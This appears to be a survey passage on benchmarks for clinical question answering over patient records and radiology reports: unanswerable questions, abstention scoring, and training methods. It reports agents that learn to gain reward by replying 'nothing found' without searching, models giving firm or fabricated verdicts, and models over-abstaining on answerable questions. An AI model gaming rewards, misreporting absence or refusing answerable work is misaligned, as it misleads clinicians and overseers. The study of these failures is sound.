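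The average for unanswerable questions also combines very different rates for different types of question. With the one-step method, Gemini identified 98% of small talk, such as a question about coffee, as unanswerable, but only 54% of the new questions about plausible columns that the database lacks. With the two-step method, it identified 79% of the missing-column questions. The query may explain this difference, because a working query suggests that the database can answer the question. However, the comparison does not prove this, because the two methods also used different instructions.

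Ambiguous questions were harder still for Gemini, especially those with vague words such as "enough doses". In one example, the question was just "Albumin?" and the query returned an empty result. Instead of labeling the question ambiguous, a model could rewrite the query until it returned something, in this case the word "albumin" from the list of laboratory tests. A checker that treats an empty result as a fault could also rewrite a query whose empty result was correct. SCARE has no separate category for empty-answer questions, so it does not measure how often this happens.

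### Clinical questions that the record cannot settle

The questions so far ask for data. Clinicians also ask for judgments, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan, and the record may hold plenty of relevant data without settling the matter. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, turned 25 questions of this kind into 750 cases from MIMIC-IV, including discharge summaries and radiology reports as well as tables. An agent must reply with "Yes", "No" or one of two indeterminate verdicts:

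- **Lack of data:** the record does not hold the evidence needed. In the kidney example, this applies if staff took no blood creatinine measurement in the 48 hours after the scan. It also applies if they took only one and it was not raised, because a later peak could have gone unmeasured.
- **Medically ambiguous:** the evidence is there but supports more than one reasonable conclusion. A patient on long-term dialysis is an example, since the usual creatinine thresholds do not apply.

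In August 2026, the researchers published results for 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and several open-weight models. Overall accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. In a shorter article on the benchmark, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) report that the systems performed worst on the two indeterminate verdicts. When one of these was correct, the systems gave a firm "Yes" or "No" in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases. All 16 made the opposite mistake less often, calling the case indeterminate 7.3% to 16.5% of the time when a firm verdict was correct.

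In one case, systems were asked whether the record established what had triggered confusion in a patient with liver failure. The patient had stopped taking a relevant medicine, a plausible trigger, but also had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection. Because the record did not rule out infection, a dangerous cause, the correct verdict was lack of data. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a firm verdict anyway, and seven ruled out infection based on other tests, such as blood and urine cultures.

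In these firm verdicts, the systems cited real evidence but drew a stronger conclusion than it allowed. The verdicts are therefore not fabricated answers in the sense used for the other benchmarks, and the rates of 21% to 55% are not comparable with the last column of the EHR-RobustGym table. The systems often repeated the same wrong verdict over three attempts, so running the agent again would not reliably expose the problem.

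The reference verdicts are uncertain. Three language models produced them by majority vote, and clinicians decided the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. Clinicians also checked 70 of the majority verdicts and agreed with all 46 unanimous ones but only 18 of the 24 decided 2–1. If that rate held for all 183 verdicts decided 2–1, about 46 of the 750 verdicts (6%) would differ from a clinician's. Two of the three models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested on the benchmark, which may have raised their scores.

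## Questions that clinical notes and reports do not answer

A benchmark builder can confirm that a patient has no phosphate result by rerunning a query and inspecting the rows. Clinical notes and reports don't allow this check, so people have to judge whether a text leaves a question unanswered. A word search isn't enough, because a text can answer a question without using any of its words. *RadQA* (Soni, Gudala and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Are there any infiltrates in the lung?" The X-ray report contains neither "infiltrates" nor "lung", but a physician will recognize "diffuse bilateral pulmonary opacities" as the answer.

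### How annotators decide that a report gives no answer

RadQA is a set of questions about radiology reports, in which radiologists describe and interpret scans. Soni and colleagues took 1,009 reports on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. Physicians wrote the questions after reading only the referral, in which the ordering doctor explains the reason for the scan, so some of the questions have no answer in the report. Unanswerable questions that arise this way are probably more realistic than ones written to have no answer.

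Two annotators then read each full report independently and marked the shortest passage that answers the question. They could mark one passage in the Findings section, which describes the images, and one in the Impression section, which summarizes the findings. If they found no answer, they marked the question unanswerable. They resolved disagreements after every 10 reports at first, and later after every 100.

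The annotators initially chose exactly the same answer only about half of the time. Soni and colleagues examined 100 of the questions on which the annotators differed, and in 27 of these one annotator had marked a passage while the other had marked the question unanswerable. One such question was whether there was fluid in the interstitial spaces, which are part of the lung tissue. One annotator marked "pleural fluid layering on the right", but the final label was "no answer", presumably because pleural fluid lies around the lung. Another question was whether an X-ray showed consolidated lungs. One annotator marked "patchy opacities", and that became the final answer.

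In the published data described in *RadQA* (Soni and Roberts, 2022), an unanswerable question has an empty list of answers and the field `is_impossible` set to true. The format has no field for recording disagreement about whether an answer exists. A benchmark builder should keep both original verdicts, because a model that fails only on disputed questions has a smaller problem than one that fails on clear ones.

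The label also applies to one section of the report at a time. In the sample that Soni and Roberts publish, the question is whether the cardiac silhouette, the outline of the heart, has enlarged. The Findings section states that the heart is "enlarged in size", but the Impression doesn't mention its size. The data set stores each question twice, once for each section, so this one appears once with an answer and once as unanswerable. The 3,074 questions make 6,148 entries. Of these, 1,754 (29%) are labeled unanswerable, although the other section answers some of them.

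### "Not mentioned" and "no effusion"

A report that states "no effusion" answers the question of whether the patient has an effusion. RadQA counts such denials as answers, and Soni and colleagues found them in 23 of the 100 answerable questions they sampled. A written denial is the free-text equivalent of the refuted case in a database. A model that calls this question unanswerable leaves out a finding that is in the report. If the report never mentions effusions, a model that replies "no effusion" is making up a finding.

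Some tests of negation do not cover concepts that the text never mentions. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark on clinical text, includes a task with 2,376 phrases and sentences from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The model labels a concept "Yes" if the sentence affirms it and "No" if the sentence mentions and negates it. There is no label for a concept that the sentence does not mention, so a high score is no evidence that a model can recognize such cases.

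Implied denials are harder to classify. The RadQA annotators accepted "Unremarkable right hip radiograph" as the answer to a question about hip fractures. They also accepted "Barium passes freely through the esophagus" for a question about a mass obstructing the upper digestive tract. Neither passage mentions a fracture or a mass. Annotation guidelines should specify when a general statement of normality counts as an answer, since two careful readers could otherwise disagree about whether the passage answers the question.

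### Token overlap with an empty key

RadQA uses the same scoring as SQuAD 2.0, which counts the words that the reply shares with the answer key. Precision here is the share of the reply's words that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's words that are in the reply. F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two. As in retrieval scoring, an empty key makes recall 0/0, so in that case SQuAD 2.0 gives an abstention a score of 1 and any other reply a score of 0.

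In the sample report, the Impression reads "Findings consistent with pulmonary edema due to CHF" (congestive heart failure), followed by "Bilateral pleural effusions". The Impression contains no answer to whether the heart has enlarged, so its answer key is empty. The table shows how three invented replies score against this key and against the key for the Findings.

| Reply | Impression (empty key) | Findings (key: "enlarged in size") |
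|---|---|---|
| Empty reply, counted as an abstention | 1 | 0 |
| "heart is enlarged in size" | 0 | 0.75 |
| "heart size is not mentioned" | 0 | 0.25 |

The second reply has five words, three of which are in the Findings key, so its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/3 and its F1 is 0.75. The third reply is correct for the Impression but scores 0 because it contains words. For the Findings, it wrongly reports that the answer is absent, yet it scores 0.25 because it shares the word "size" with the key. A benchmark builder therefore has to convert replies that report absence into abstentions before calculating F1, or ask the model to indicate separately whether the question is answerable.

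### Thirteen models on radiology reports

Even with that conversion, F1 combines two decisions: whether the report answers the question, and which passage contains the answer. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, October 2026) measured them separately for 13 models on the RadQA test set, which has 614 questions about 104 reports. Of the questions, 460 are answerable and 154 (25%) are not. Since 614 is a tenth of RadQA's 6,148 entries, the test set presumably also counts each section separately.

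The models had to return the shortest exact quotation that answered the question, or mark the question unanswerable. Sinha and McDonald report two error rates in addition to F1. The false-answer rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that it declined. Because the models had to quote the report, a false answer is normally a real passage that doesn't answer the question. The table shows results for prompts that contained no examples.

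| Model | F1 | Exact match | False answers | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.748 | 48.2% | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.738 | 45.1% | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.717 | 43.6% | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.714 | 38.6% | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.701 | 38.8% | 16.9% | 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.701 | 40.9% | 15.6% | 13.5% |
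| Mistral Large 3 | 0.686 | 41.0% | 16.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.681 | 38.3% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.676 | 38.9% | 26.0% | 13.0% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 0.672 | 37.5% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.669 | 37.6% | 16.2% | 14.1% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.588 | 35.8% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Models with almost the same F1 can make very different mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaMA 4 Maverick differ by only 0.007 in F1, but Maverick gave about 35 false answers and Sonnet gave 18. Their scores are close because Maverick also declined fewer answerable questions, about 28 compared with Sonnet's 59. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid false answers would choose Sonnet, but it couldn't tell that from F1 alone.

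A program that always abstains on RadQA would have an F1 of 0.25, the share of unanswerable questions. In 2022, Soni and colleagues trained a model only on emrQA, an older clinical data set without unanswerable questions. The model marked nearly every RadQA question unanswerable and scored 0.25 on one part of the data and 0.35 on another.

Across all 13 models, the decision whether to answer was wrong for 13% of the questions. More often, in 35% of cases, the model quoted a passage that overlapped substantially with the answer key but did not match it exactly. Only 2% of replies missed the right passage almost completely. None of the models matched the F1 of 0.775 that an earlier system reached after training on RadQA, or the annotators' average of about 0.845.

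### What one unanswerable example changed

Sinha and McDonald then added worked examples to the prompt, one at a time. The first question could be answered from the report's Findings, the second from its Impression, and the third could not be answered. The third question asked about gallbladder stones, and the report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient who no longer had a gallbladder. The prompt's only explanation was that the report did not mention the information.

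| Examples in the prompt | Mean F1 | False answers | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.692 | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| Findings | 0.698 | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Findings and Impression | 0.706 | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Findings, Impression and unanswerable | 0.693 | 14.3% | 14.2% |

To find out what caused the drop in F1 after the third example, they divided the change into two parts. If *d* is the change in a question's score and *n* is the number of questions, then:

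change in F1 = (sum of *d* over *E*) / n + (sum of *d* over all other questions) / n

*E* is the set of answerable questions that the model answered both times, so the first part measures only how well it chose the passage. The second part covers abstentions and any change in the decision to answer. F1 fell by 0.0126 because the second part fell by 0.0127 and the first rose by 0.0001. The example therefore affected when the models chose to answer but had practically no effect on how well they quoted.

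The third example led to a total of 272 new abstentions on answerable questions across the 13 models. Useful caution would have removed mostly poor answers, but the withdrawn answers had an average F1 of 0.701, almost as high as the 0.745 of those the models kept. After adjustment for differences between models, the withdrawn answers scored 0.035 lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.084 lower to 0.014 higher. The models therefore showed no detectable preference for withdrawing weak answers, although a modest one remains possible.

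Ministral 3 14B illustrates selective abstention. After the two answerable examples, it gave no answer to 22 questions that it had previously answered. Its earlier answers to those questions had an average F1 of 0.083, compared with 0.676 for the answers it kept.

The extra caution reduced false answers by a net 55, as the models withdrew 73 and gave 18 new ones. LLaMA 4 Scout alone accounted for 34 of the 55. About three quarters of the 272 withdrawn answers had an F1 of at least 0.5, so the models gave up nearly four reasonably good answers for each false answer avoided on net. That may be worthwhile where a false answer could change treatment, but probably not where a clinician will reread the report anyway.

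These results come from a single unanswerable example, which was always the third and last in the prompt. The experiment can't show whether a third example of another kind would have had the same effect, or whether an example in which the answer was more clearly absent would have made the models more selective. No radiologist checked whether the withdrawn answers were clinically correct. An agent that searches structured records may respond differently to such an example.

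Better reading may not reduce false answers either. Sinha and McDonald compared reports and found that a model was no less likely to give false answers to a report's unanswerable questions when it quoted more accurately on the answerable ones. The comparison was noisy because each report had only about four answerable questions.

A method that targeted the decision to answer worked better. It kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. Without examples in the prompt, this lowered the false-answer rate by 4 points and raised over-abstention by 1 point, with no detectable change in F1. But it needs 13 model calls per question, and Sinha and McDonald do not present it as ready for clinical use.

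### Other benchmarks on clinical text

| Benchmark | Source text | Label for a missing answer | Score for a missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadQA | Radiology reports | Empty list and `is_impossible` | 1 for abstaining, otherwise 0 |
| LongHealth | Long records of fictional patients | A "Cannot be answered" option | Accuracy |
| MedLoCoMo | Synthetic conversations based on hospital records | A fixed sentence | Abstention accuracy |
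| ArchEHR-QA | Excerpts from discharge summaries | None | None |

Like RadQA, the early data set RxWhyQA includes unanswerable questions. *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (2023), a review of the field, describes these questions as not very realistic because they are built from templates.

LongHealth has 400 multiple-choice questions about 20 fictional patients. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) describes its three tasks: answering from long documents, answering when unrelated documents are mixed in, and recognizing that the information is not available. The multiple-choice format makes scoring simple, but including an option for unavailable information hints that the answer may be missing. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) count LongHealth among their easiest benchmarks, but the average scores they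 report, 82.9% and 80.2%, are for the first two tasks and do not measure whether models recognize missing information.

*MedLoCoMo* (2026) used a language model to turn the hospital records of 100 MIMIC-IV patients into conversations between doctor and patient, averaging about 74,500 tokens each. For each admission, the model also wrote two answerable questions and a plausible one that the conversation does not answer. The reference answer to the unanswerable question is always "the question is not answerable", but the scoring accepts equivalent wordings. Human reviewers checked about 300 questions of all types and found no errors.

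The combined score is a weighted average in which unanswerable questions make up a third. The last row is calculated from this share.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Correct abstentions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2% | 90.2% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.1% | 92.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.4% | 38.8% | 51.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 25.1% | 64.6% | 38.2% |
| Lingshu-32B | 24.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% |
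| Gemma3-4B | 18.6% | 0.7% | 12.6% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |

The medical models MedGemma-27B and Lingshu-32B answer about equally well, but MedGemma's combined score is more than twice as high because Lingshu never abstains correctly. Six of the 13 models tested score below a program that always abstains. *MedLoCoMo* warns that frequent abstention can raise the combined score of a model that is poor at finding answers.

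ArchEHR-QA has no questions with missing answers. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) matched patients' questions from a health forum with discharge summaries in MIMIC. For each question, they reviewed the ten closest summaries and kept only those that could serve as evidence for an answer. The first version has 134 cases. According to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), the current edition has 167 cases and four tasks, including finding the sentences that support an answer, but none of the tasks scores abstention.

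ArchEHR-QA's annotators, however, had to judge relevance, labeling each sentence as essential, supplementary or not relevant to the question. Clinicians who reviewed the first labels kept 2,653 of 3,450 (77%), and a second reviewer kept 2,874 (83%) of the resulting labels. Most second-round changes moved a sentence from essential to supplementary. If experts disagree this often about single sentences, they may not easily agree that an entire note lacks an answer.

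A benchmark without unanswerable questions can still reveal false claims that information is missing from a note. Soni and Demner-Fushman describe a Llama 4 reply with the false statement that the note gave no specific order for taking the prescribed medications, although it included instructions for gradually reducing a steroid. The researchers found this error by reading the reply, because the benchmark's scores measure cited sentences and similarity to a clinician's answer and have no separate category for it.

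## Training and prompting agents to report absence

When developers train an agent on a benchmark, the share and scoring of empty-answer questions affect what the agent learns. If "nothing found" earns a point without requiring a search, training will favor that reply whether or not the agent has searched.

### Why the agent learns "nothing found" first

Knorr and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on FHIR-AgentBench with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earn a reward. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question.

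An attempt earned 1 if the final answer had the right format and the LLM judge accepted it, and 0 otherwise. Training raised the agent's correctness on the 424 validation questions from 19.7% to 76.7%. A program that always replies "nothing found" would score 26%, which is higher than the agent's score before training.

The agent first learned to report that nothing matched, which Knorr and colleagues call the easiest reward to get. It then improved on questions that require work with the data but became less accurate on the empty ones. The overall gain is still mostly real progress, because even if the final agent got all 110 empty questions right, it must have answered at least 68% of the others correctly.

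The order follows from how GRPO uses rewards. The agent makes eight attempts at each question, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, the rewards are identical and the agent learns nothing from the question. With a success rate of *p* per attempt, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. If the agent replies "nothing found" 30% of the time to a question with no matching record, eight attempts give a mixed result 94% of the time. For a question that takes several correct steps and that the agent answers correctly in 2% of attempts, the figure is 15%.

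On that harder question, a wrong date and a false absence report both earn 0, so training doesn't discourage "nothing found" until the agent sometimes gets the right answer. After that, "nothing found" has a negative advantage on that question. This probably makes the agent less likely to give that reply on empty questions too, which would explain the later loss.

Two versions of the training reached 64% and 62% after 3,000 steps. A third, which discarded every question on which all eight attempts had the same result, reached 77% in fewer steps. This rule also discards a question that no record matches if the agent always gets it right, until the agent starts to fail on it.

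The agent's instructions included the rule "Every claim must trace to a print() output or computation", but the reward depended only on the final reply. An agent whose search failed could therefore still earn the point on a question whose correct answer was empty.

### Training on only one kind of question

Qiao and colleagues directly tested how the mix of questions matters. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-8B to imitate successful runs by stronger models on EHR-RobustGym. A NULL reply still counts only if the agent's searches justify it.

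| Training examples | Success on supported questions | Success on unsupported questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 supported | 35.4% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 unsupported | 0.0% | 51.8% |
| 500 of each | 30.1% | 29.4% |
| 1,000 of each | 39.8% | 42.8% |

The agent trained only on supported questions could use its tools, and 59.6% of its tool calls on unsupported questions ran successfully, but it almost never established that something was missing. The agent trained only on unsupported questions answered none of the supported ones. Its average over both kinds is still 25.9%, not far below the 29.8% of the agent trained on 500 of each, so a combined score would largely hide this failure.

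Replacing half of the supported examples with unsupported ones lowered performance on supported questions by only about 5 points. Results were similar whether the 1,000 mixed examples came from 1,000 different pairs (31.6%) or from 500 complete pairs (28.3%). Qiao and colleagues tested only even and one-sided mixes, so their results do not show which share of unsupported questions works best.

### Equal on answers, far apart on absence

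The researchers then continued training with three other methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of good and bad attempts at the same question. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and GRPO both learn from the agent's own new attempts, but PPO compares an attempt's reward with a second network's prediction, while GRPO compares it with the rewards of a group of attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures for the three levels of missing data.

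| Training | Supported | Unsupported | Replied NULL when unsupported | Share of those NULLs with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 0.6% | 20.3% | 2.9% |
| Imitation only | 48.8% | 40.3% | 68.8% | 58.5% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 49.5% | 54.8% | 86.4% | 63.4% |
| Imitation, then PPO | 62.8% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 62.8% | 37.7% | 45.1% | 83.5% |

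The PPO and GRPO agents tied on supported questions but differed by 21 points on unsupported ones. The GRPO agent had slightly better evidence for its NULL answers, but it gave far fewer of them than the PPO agent, and fewer than it had before this stage of training. On 55% of the unsupported questions, it gave either an answer other than NULL or no valid reply.

This does not show that PPO is the better algorithm, because each result comes from a single training run and GRPO was well ahead on Qwen3-8B, scoring 51.8% and 39.5% to PPO's 29.9% and 22.8%. But a developer who tested the two 32B agents only on answerable questions would have had no reason to prefer either.

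Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem. DPO raised its success on unsupported questions from 31.8% to 45.2% but cut its success on supported ones from 52.5% to 25.3%. On laboratory questions, supported success fell from 59.2% to 11.5%. The share of unsupported questions to which it replied NULL also rose from 48% to 70%, so it probably became too ready to report absence in general.

The mix of questions can also change unintentionally during training. In a separate experiment, the models learned from their own attempts, and later rounds kept only questions with at least one success and one failure in eight tries. The pool started with 495 supported and 505 unsupported questions. By Llama's last round, 3 supported and 241 unsupported questions remained.

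GPT-5.2 judged the evidence for NULL replies during PPO and GRPO training and again in the final test. An agent may therefore have learned to produce evidence that GPT-5.2 in particular accepts. A second judge, or a sample labeled by people, would help rule that out.

### Penalties can teach an agent to give up

The reliability score suggests changing the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *KARL* (2026), a study of factual questions, found that this reward can make a model abstain too often early in training, and that the model does not recover.

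If the agent answers a hard question wrongly six times and abstains twice, the average reward is −0.75. By the same calculation as before, abstaining gets an advantage of +1.7 and answering gets −0.6, so the agent learns to abstain on the question before it has ever answered it correctly. Once it abstains in all eight attempts, the rewards are identical and provide no training signal to try answering again.

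*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains this collapse theoretically, as a caveat to the error-penalized scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. It favors training a model to be correct and to state its confidence accurately, then deciding when it should abstain only once it is in use. A scoring rule that works well for comparing finished agents can therefore be a poor training reward.

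Another option is to penalize abstention on questions that have an answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) compared penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1. Without a penalty, the model was best at declining unanswerable questions, but it also declined many more answerable ones, and its accuracy on those dropped sharply. The full penalty gave better accuracy and fewer wrongful refusals than the half penalty, while performance on unanswerable questions stayed strong. For patient records, this supports penalizing a false "no record found" in training as well as in the final score.

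### Telling the agent to check its evidence

Prompting takes fewer resources than training. Qiao and colleagues tested the effect of adding an instruction to check the evidence to the prompts of seven models accessed through APIs. The change in success on unsupported questions ranged from a 0.5-point drop for GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 to a 6.1-point gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude also gained 5.6 points on supported questions, so the instruction did not just make it more cautious. They ran each setting only once, so changes of two or three points could be due to chance.

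The instruction could make weaker models less successful. With it, untrained Qwen3-14B replied NULL to 88% of unsupported questions, up from 69%, but its success fell from 5.9% to 3.7% because even fewer of those replies had supporting evidence. The Encounter-status hint and the added radiology example, described earlier, also changed how often models reported absence without making them better at recognizing it.

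*AbstentionBench* reports a more encouraging result. A prompt listing situations in which a model should not answer increased abstention without a significant loss of precision. But the benchmark does not require models to justify abstaining with a search, and abstention backed by a search is harder to produce by instruction.

### Filters and confidence thresholds

A system can also produce an answer first and then decide whether to show it. Most entrants in the EHRSQL 2024 competition did this, using models that are now well out of date.

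The winning team (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *LG AI Research & KAIST at EHRSQL 2024*) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the competition's data, in which only 450 of 5,124 training questions were unanswerable. They then ran the model on the validation and test questions, added those it labeled unanswerable to the training data, and trained it again. Lee and colleagues caution that this method may not directly apply in live use, where questions arrive one at a time.

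Two filters followed. One rejected any query that failed to run or returned nothing. The other rejected queries containing a very uncertain token, as measured by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The published scores give the number of wrong answers on the 1,163 validation questions:

| Filters | Wrong answers | Correct answers and abstentions |
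|---|---|---|
| None | 175 | 940 |
| Reject failed and empty queries | 10 | 1,093 |
| Also reject uncertain queries | 2 | 1,051 |

Rejecting failed and empty queries was far more effective than the entropy filter, which removed a further eight wrong answers but reduced correct responses by a net 42. The large gain from rejecting these queries suggests that few answerable questions in the competition had an empty result. On FHIR-AgentBench, rejecting empty results would turn many correct findings of "no matching record" into "this question is unanswerable".

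Kim, Han and Kim (2024), in *ProbGate at EHRSQL 2024*, ranked queries by the average probability of their ten least certain tokens, leaving out standard SQL words such as SELECT. They rejected the 425 least certain of the 1,167 test questions, although only 233 were unanswerable, so at least 192 of the rejected questions had an answer. Together with a check for queries that failed to run, this cut the wrong answers from 309 to 9. However, they used test-set scores to help choose the cutoff. Those scores revealed the share of unanswerable questions, which a hospital would have to estimate.

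Other teams combined several checks. *LTRC-IIITH at EHRSQL 2024* (Thomas, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that came sixth. It used one model to decide whether the database could answer a question and another to write the query, then rejected queries with low confidence or errors. The runners-up showed a query only if three models agreed.

Song, Jeong and Sung (2025), in *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation*, applied the idea to TrustEHRAgent, an agent that rates its confidence from 0 to 10 at each step of its work. A language model then uses the question, the steps and the proposed answer to produce an overall confidence between 0 and 1. The agent shows the answer only if this confidence reaches a threshold τ.

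Their measure, HCAcc@k%, is the largest share of all questions that the agent can answer correctly while at least k% of the answers it shows are right:

HCAcc@k% = max over τ of (correct answers shown / all questions), if wrong answers shown / answers shown ≤ (100 − k)%

| Required reliability | MIMIC-III | eICU, another intensive care database |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| 70% | 44.2% | 25.3% |
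| 90% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

Two comparison agents with confidence scores got 0% at the 70% level on both databases. At the 90% level, however, TrustEHRAgent could show answers to fewer than 4% of the questions. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the formula uses whichever threshold works best on the test results.

A confidence threshold can filter out answers the agent is unsure of, but it will not filter out a confident but false report that no record exists, such as one based on a search with the wrong code.

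### Whether more reasoning helps

In 2025, *AbstentionBench* found that two models trained to reason at length abstained less than the ordinary models they were built from. On questions that called for abstention, the rate fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. The models' written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the definite answers that followed.

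The study also tested one family of models at successive stages of training. Imitation and preference training mostly improved abstention, except on questions that lacked necessary context. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced abstention, probably because those tasks always reward a definite answer, much as training only on supported questions does.

Newer tests mostly agree that more reasoning does not help models abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all seven reasoning models it tested abstained less well than people did. The gap between their performance at answering and at abstaining was also wider than in non-reasoning models. The reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, so the extra text evidently did not help them abstain.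 In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that prompting models to reason slightly improved abstention in the smallest models and worsened it in the larger ones.

None of these tests involves searching a patient record, where reasoning can also help an agent find the right table or code. Qiao and colleagues did not compare GPT-5.4's highest reasoning setting with lower ones, so their results do not show what effect the setting had. A builder should test several reasoning settings on both kinds of question instead of assuming the highest is safest.

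### What to track during training

The average reward can rise while an agent gets worse at one kind of question. In the training curves that Knorr and colleagues published, a jump for one type of record often coincided with a drop for another. Three error rates, measured on held-out questions at every checkpoint, make such trades visible:

| Rate | What to count | Out of | Possible cause if it rises |
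|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated answers | Specific answers | Empty-answer questions | Training that rewards definite answers, or too few empty questions |
| False absence reports | "Nothing found" | Questions with an answer | A reward that accepts absence without a search |
| Over-abstention | "I cannot answer" | Questions with an answer | No cost for declining an answerable question |

Evaluations should report these rates together with the share of correct absence reports that are backed by a proper search, because an agent can also lower the first rate by guessing "nothing found" more often.

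The rules for classifying replies have to stay the same. Moon found that one way of coding a model's replies counted 20% of them as abstentions and another counted 1%, a difference larger than many training effects. The held-out set also needs enough questions with no matching record. With 110 of them, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a small change between two checkpoints may be noise.

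A trained agent may have learned to recognize questions with no matching record by their wording instead of checking the record. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* found that simple classifiers that saw only the question text performed as well as its fine-tuned models, and that the fine-tuned models gave identical answers to the same question in different scenes. The equivalent check for patient records is to ask the same question about several patients, only some of whom have a matching entry.
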